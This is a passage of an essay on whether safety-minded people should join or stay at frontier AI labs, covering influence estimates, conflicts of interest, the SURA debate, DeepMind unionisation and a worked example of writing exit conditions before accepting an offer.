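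Labs adopt safety work most readily when it doesn't delay a release. A few percent of a lab's computing power is a lot for a research team and a small loss to everyone else, whereas an extra month of testing holds up the whole company. But even computing power can be hard to get. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to the team Jan Leike led, and he said when he left that the team had been struggling to get enough.

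Advice works only if someone with authority wants it. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on Leike's team, wrote a memo calling OpenAI's defences against foreign spies badly inadequate. After a security incident, he sent it to some board members. He says the company formally warned him for this and, when it fired him in April 2024, told him the memo was a major reason. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Two months after firing him, it appointed a former head of the National Security Agency to its board, so he may have been right about security.

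A vote or a veto can give less influence in practice than it appears to. Lovely writes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that when DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, they turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much. Google, unlike Facebook, had agreed that an independent ethics board would govern any AGI they built. The board met once, in 2015. In 2017 the founders tried to break away, Google raised pay and share awards for them and their staff in response, and they stayed.

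OpenAI's board had a much stronger veto, because it controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

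This revolt is the most successful collective action by lab staff so far, and they used it to overturn a check on the company's leader. Many took part out of loyalty to Altman or fear that the company would collapse, and a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion would have made some of them rich. The board also explained itself so poorly that staff could reasonably think it had acted badly. Still, the case is a reason not to assume that organised staff would make a lab more careful.

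Other staff protests have achieved less. Google let Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, lapse in 2019 after widespread employee opposition, but Palantir took over the work. In 2024 Google fired 50 people who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. Lovely reports that in 2026 over 600 employees asked Google's chief executive to refuse classified work, but the company signed a deal for such work anyway. They were well under 1% of Google's staff, whereas the signatories at OpenAI were over 90% of the company and had another employer ready to hire them.

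The last way to have influence is to be present at a crisis. In November 2023, Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, and he took the danger of superintelligence very seriously. He voted to remove Altman, then three days later signed the staff letter and said he deeply regretted his part in the removal.

The best-known success comes from outside AI. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. Years later he said the country was lucky he was on shift, because he had a civilian education while his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. His explanation is almost exactly premise 2, and he may well have been right. But judging the alarm was Petrov's job, whereas an engineer three teams away from a decision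 may hear about it only afterwards.

An applicant can use cases like these to make a rough estimate of their influence. For each route, the estimate is the chance that an occasion arises, times the chance that the applicant changes the outcome, times the effect if they do. The table gives invented figures for two years in a job like the one in the earlier worked example. It uses the same points of risk, each a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction.

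| Route | Chance of an occasion | Chance you change the outcome | Points removed if you do | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research or tools | 50% | 40% | 12 | 2.4 |
| Advice | 80% | 10% | 20 | 1.6 |
| Vote or veto | 0% | – | – | 0 |
| Collective pressure | 20% | 1% | 500 | 1.0 |
| Crisis | 5% | 5% | 480 | 1.2 |
| **Total** | | | | **6.2** |

In that example, with a 30% chance that the post would otherwise stay empty, joining helped only if the applicant's care removed more than 5.7 points. This applicant's total is just above that, but nobody can tell in advance whether their chance of changing the outcome of a crisis is 5% or 2%. At 2%, the total falls to about 5.5 and joining does slight harm. An applicant who needs the bottom two rows to justify the job has reason to doubt the result. The estimates in the top two rows are more useful because a year in the job will show whether they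 were roughly right.

### How staying affects judgement

The estimate also assumes that the applicant's views won't have changed by the time a crisis comes. Lab staff earn money, make friends and take a side in a competition, and research on conflicts of interest suggests that they will underestimate how much this affects them. In a survey published in 2001 by Michael Steinman, Michael Shlipak and Stephen McPhee, 61% of junior doctors said that gifts and other promotions from drug companies didn't affect their own prescribing, but only 16% thought the same of other doctors.

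In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs of participants read the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and each guessed what the judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. When they learned their roles before reading the file, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,600 higher than the defendants'. When they read the file first, the gap was only about $6,900. Given the bonus, most probably believed their guesses, but knowing their roles had affected how they read the evidence. An applicant who wants a fair view of a lab should therefore form one and write it down before accepting the job.

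Disclosing a financial interest protects listeners less than it seems to. In a 2005 study by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of the coins in a jar. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20, or about $24 when they had to disclose this incentive. Disclosure may have made them feel free to exaggerate, and their listeners didn't discount the advice enough. Lab employees are right to mention their shares in public statements, but listeners may still trust them too much.

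Unvested shares matter most, because an employee who leaves loses them. A contributor to the forum discussion *What if AI safety employees unionised* struggled to imagine a large fraction of lab staff giving theirs up. The incentive to stay also grows with the share price, so an employee at a successful lab has the most to lose around the time the lab's models become most dangerous.

Friendships are harder to measure. Someone who resigns over a launch has to tell friends who may have worked weekends on it that what they did was dangerous. But people also listen to their friends, so an employee who kept their distance from colleagues would have less influence.

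The mix of people also changes if worried employees leave faster than others. Suppose a lab has 200 worried employees and 800 others. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second leave each year, about 69 and 583 remain after three years, and the worried share has fallen from 20% to 11%. New hires could restore it, but hiring teams may start to filter out safety-minded people if they get a reputation for slowing the company down, according to a comment in *Unions for AI safety?*. Those who stay then hear fewer objections each year and may conclude that the objections were weak. Talking regularly to people who left is an easy way to correct for this.

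Staff can also get into the habit of judging their rivals' motives uncharitably. Coxon and Zarkesh both described this at Anthropic, and it probably happens at other labs too. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, a DeepMind employee told Steinhorn (2026) that people at Anthropic blindly follow their founder more than people at other labs do, which is an uncharitable guess. In experiments published in 1999, Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich found that people expected others, including their own spouses, to claim credit more selfishly than they actually did.

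This habit is dangerous in a race. In the earlier stag hunt with a 20% risk, a company should stop if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to stop too. If the true chance is 55%, but staff habitually subtract 15 points from any favourable estimate about the rival, they will put it at 40% and their company will build when it should have stopped.

### The SURA dispute

In the autumn of 2026, a post by Scott Alexander started a public argument over whether worried people should stay in the labs. Alexander argued against SURA, the view that worried companies and staff should stop now and warn the public. As Mowshowitz quotes him, SURA also applies to countries and comes "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Under SURA, employees should quit whether they work on capabilities or alignment, even if they think their company is better than its competitors.

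Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause. His fallback, Plan C, is to keep careful companies ahead. He thinks Plan A will probably fail and that Plan C worked in many of the futures where humanity survives. Plan C needs people inside the leading companies who take alignment seriously. He argues that if they all leave, the world loses its fallback and gains only a slightly better chance of a pause. He thinks SURA might even make a pause less likely.

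In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) supports him with an economic argument. Precautions require money and time, so a company can take them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which makes an immediate pause less valuable to him than to most people in this debate. An AI company that was hiring engineers sponsored his post. He promises that his views are independent of the sponsor, but that promise is weak evidence, since the doctors in Steinman's survey would have said the same about themselves.

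Mowshowitz agrees with more of Alexander's case than his title suggests. He accepts that a pause is the best outcome but may not happen, and he calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also accepts that the world should prepare for both outcomes, but not that every person or group must. He disagrees mainly about what happens when a few more people stop. A mass exodus could damage Plan C, but he tentatively expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C.

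A simple formula shows what they would have to estimate to settle this. Let *a* be the chance of a global pause, *S* the chance that humanity survives if there is one, and *C* the chance that it survives if there isn't. The overall chance of survival is

*a* × *S* + (1 − *a*) × *C*

Suppose a wave of resignations raises *a* by 5 percentage points but lowers *C*, because the labs lose careful people. For *S* at 90%, the table shows how far *C* could fall before the resignations did more harm than good.

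| Chance of a pause beforehand | Chance of survival without one | Largest acceptable fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 1.8 points |
| 50% | 60% | 3.3 points |
| 10% | 20% | 4.1 points |

The first row is close to Alexander's view that even a small loss of talent at the careful labs outweighs the gain. The last row is closer to the view of people who think alignment is nearly hopeless without a pause. They can accept more than twice as much damage to a plan they expect to fail. If Mowshowitz is right that moderate versions of SURA also help Plan C, there is no trade-off to calculate.

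The effect of resignations is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Mowshowitz titles one section "People Quitting Major Labs While Raising Alarms Obviously Works", and Coxon's resignation is good evidence that it can work. But Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, says that most earlier warnings went unnoticed, and that events in 2026 then made people more receptive. That fits the earlier comparison with Leike and Sharma, and suggests that the fifth or tenth such resignation will achieve much less than Coxon's did unless something else has just gone wrong.

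They would also have to agree on how much of a lead the careful companies have, which depends on which companies count as careful. CA23 expects Anthropic alone to have less than a month of lead time to use. But Vitalik Buterin describes Plan C as a pause that the alignment-minded companies coordinate among themselves at the critical point. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all took part, the relevant lead would be over everyone else, and one estimate puts China eight months behind. So Plan C works much better if staff at the three companies trust one another, and habitually assuming the worst about rivals weakens both Alexander's plan and any treaty.

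Some of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers. Mowshowitz objects morally to building something that might kill everyone, whatever the strategy. Buterin complains, in part, that Alexander has abandoned his own principles. In the 2010s Alexander argued that people should prefer "asymmetric weapons", methods such as honest debate that work better for those who are right, to symmetric ones such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks Plan C violates the principle, which goes back to the Golden Rule and Kant, that you should treat people in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

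Alexander could answer that his plan passes this test, because if every lab supported a pause and raced only while nobody else would join one, they would all pause. Rivals can't easily tell such a lab from one that only wants to win, but the lab could show them the difference by trying Irving's conditional pause. Irving also argues that Alexander's conclusions don't hold against conditional pauses, and that Alexander admits deep in his post that he is attacking a weaker version.

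People who compare their reasons in detail may find they agree on a lot. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, revised their statements in private until neither wanted to change anything, and they convinced each other on many points. Even if Alexander is right that worried people have no general duty to quit, it doesn't follow that every lab job is worth keeping. His case fits an alignment researcher at a careful lab well, but it fits an engineer who makes the lab's models stronger only if extending the lab's lead does more good than speeding up the race does harm.

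### Organising before resigning

Threatening to resign gives staff strong leverage, but as the discussion in *What if AI safety employees unionised* points out, those who do resign lose all their bargaining power with the company. Staff who organise can threaten to leave together while still being there to negotiate. Alexander opposes telling them all to quit and has called on them to unionise. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is another attempt at collective action.

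Employees at Google DeepMind in Britain have gone furthest, voting in May 2026 to unionise, a first for a frontier lab. According to Lovely, they want Google to rule out technology whose main purpose is to harm people, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Two of these demands would create the kind of veto that DeepMind's founders thought they had secured in 2014, except that staff could strike if Google ignored it.

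Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that after talks about voluntary union recognition failed, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, on 12 November to order a formal ballot. A union officer said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while the company said it had acted in good faith. The union would represent roughly 1,000 to 1,200 people.

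Even if the union wins the ballot, it may not get to negotiate about what DeepMind builds. British law limits compulsory bargaining mainly to pay, hours and holidays, and Steinhorn writes that the company's lawyers argue staff can bargain only over matters like these. The employees would then have to rely on being hard to replace. DeepMind hasn't laid anyone off for years and worries about losing people, so this may be enough to win concessions the law doesn't require.

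Some of them have considered "research strikes", in which they would avoid work that significantly improves Google's models but keep making minor updates so that nobody noticed. This would require deceiving colleagues every day, which is the drawback Glover saw in secretly working slowly. It is also a poor way to bargain, because managers can't respond to a strike they don't know about. An open refusal to work on one project would be more honest and easier to settle.

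A single resignation has already helped the campaign. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher who had been part of the union effort, left over military contracts and published her employment terms, which barred staff for life from criticising the company. DeepMind is now considering changing those terms for existing staff too. Specific complaints also got results in the earlier disputes about contracts. Employees told Steinhorn that the publicity may also have made managers more cautious toward the organisers, so leaving and organising can sometimes help each other.

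The DeepMind campaign is about weapons and surveillance, and it is less clear that a union would push for slower AI. A commenter on *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* doubts that workers care as much about safety as management does, and the OpenAI revolt supports that doubt. Another forum comment notes that workers often act on dangers to themselves but much less often on harms to outsiders, such as pollution. Extinction endangers the workers too, but it doesn't feel like a workplace hazard.

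The July 2026 letter shows some support to build on, although it was addressed to the American government. Its signatories could now ask their employers for something the companies can grant, such as a promise not to release a model until outside evaluators have finished testing it. One DeepMind employee thinks concern about existential risk might be enough to start a union movement in America.

Staff who want to use this leverage may not have it for long. Lovely expects companies to replace their most expensive researchers with computer chips once AI can automate AI research. Lovely also doubts that workers can get their employers to abandon that goal, though they may be able to stop a particular contract.

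### Conditions to write before accepting

Rotblat had one reason to build the bomb, and he could tell when it no longer applied. Most people who join a lab have a vaguer reason, which they can keep believing after almost any news. Before accepting an offer, you can make your reason testable by writing down what would make you leave.

A useful condition describes an event that a stranger could check. "I'll leave if the company stops taking safety seriously" is too vague to be useful, because companies rarely announce that they have stopped and employees can always find a sign that they haven't. "I'll leave if the company releases a model before finishing the tests in its own published policy" is much better. Tying each condition to one of the five premises also helps, because the condition is then met when that reason for taking the job no longer holds.

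The plan also needs to specify what happens when a condition is met. If it only starts a period of reflection, you will reflect with the same shares, friends and loyalties that made you want to stay. Anthropic dropped a public promise to pause, and an employee's private promise is easier to drop because nobody else knows about it. It is therefore safer to send the conditions to someone outside the industry who will notice when one is met, and to agree that you will leave unless that person thinks an exception is justified. Ideally, they have no shares in the lab and don't mind annoying you.

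It helps to set review dates in advance, perhaps every six months, and to compare the lab each time with what you wrote at the start. People who compare it only with the previous review can accept a long series of small changes. If the lab's conduct gets 10% worse each quarter and you tolerate that much each time, it will be more than twice as bad after two years (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1), and you will never have found a reason to object.

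Applicants can also make it easier to leave by arranging their finances before the first day. They can ask for more salary and fewer shares, live on what their next-best job would have paid, and keep a year's expenses in savings. Employees of a listed company in America can usually arrange in advance for a broker to sell their shares on fixed dates, which also spares them from deciding each time whether to keep or sell. Giving shares away helps less than people might expect, because someone who has promised $1 million to charity may feel that quitting would take it from the people it was meant to help.

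It makes sense to read the contract at the same time, because objecting to a clause is much easier while the lab is still trying to hire you. Liguori's case shows that the employment agreement itself can ban criticism. The Anthropic co-founder who replied to Habryka said that the company had once put such terms in some contracts outside the United States.

### An example, from offer to exit

Ruth is an engineer with an offer to help train models at a frontier lab. The offer includes $1.2 million in shares. A quarter of them vest after one year, and the rest vest in equal quarterly amounts over the following three years. She estimates her influence at 6.2 points, as in the earlier table, so the case for joining is weak. Before she replies, she writes down four conditions for leaving and emails them to Owen, a former colleague who now teaches at a university.

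| Ruth will leave if | Premise it tests | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Rival labs accept a binding slowdown and hers refuses | 1 and 2 | Anyone who reads the news |
| The lab loosens a published safety limit within 90 days of a model exceeding it | 2 and 3 | Anyone who compares the two versions |
| Twelve months pass in which nothing she did changed a decision | 3 | Owen, from her notes |
| An outside group offers her a job that she had ranked above this one | 4 | Owen, from her original list |

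She accepts, arranges to sell her shares as they vest, and keeps a one-line record of each attempt to influence a decision. Nothing has happened by the six-month review. At twelve months, her notes show that the lab uses one of her tools, which halts a training run if a model's behaviour changes sharply, but has ignored all six pieces of her advice. Her third condition for leaving isn't met, because the lab uses the tool.

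She lowers her estimate. If she treats her original 10% chance of successful advice as one success in ten attempts, six more failures make it one in sixteen, or about 6%. The advice row falls from 1.6 points to 1.0, and her total falls to 5.6, slightly below the 5.7 she needs. Such a small difference in invented numbers means little, so she stays, but she can no longer claim that the lab is clearly safer with her in it.

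In the fourteenth month, a new model exceeds the lab's published limit for carrying out cyberattacks without human help. Three weeks later the lab raises the limit and releases the model. Ruth immediately thinks of reasons to stay: the old limit was probably too strict, a rival is about to release something similar, and she could argue for a better limit next time. Some of this may be true, but she didn't list any of it as an exception before she joined, when she could have.

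She calls Owen, who reads the second condition back to her and asks whether it has been met. It has. He asks what she has learned since writing it that she couldn't have expected, and she can't think of anything except how much she likes her team.

She tells her manager that she will resign in 30 days unless the lab restores the limit or lets an outside evaluator judge the change. Two colleagues say they will do the same. The threat can work only before they carry it out, so they use the full month. A director agrees to meet them, but the lab keeps the new limit.

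Ruth leaves at the end of the fifteenth month, keeping $375,000 in vested shares and forfeiting $825,000 in unvested ones. The lab will probably replace her within a few months. By her own estimate, her leaving hardly changes the risk in either direction, so she has no strong reason to break her promise. California's whistleblower law for AI developers probably doesn't protect her, because her job was not to assess risk. She therefore keeps confidential material out of her public statement, and she doesn't need it because the lab published both versions of the limit.
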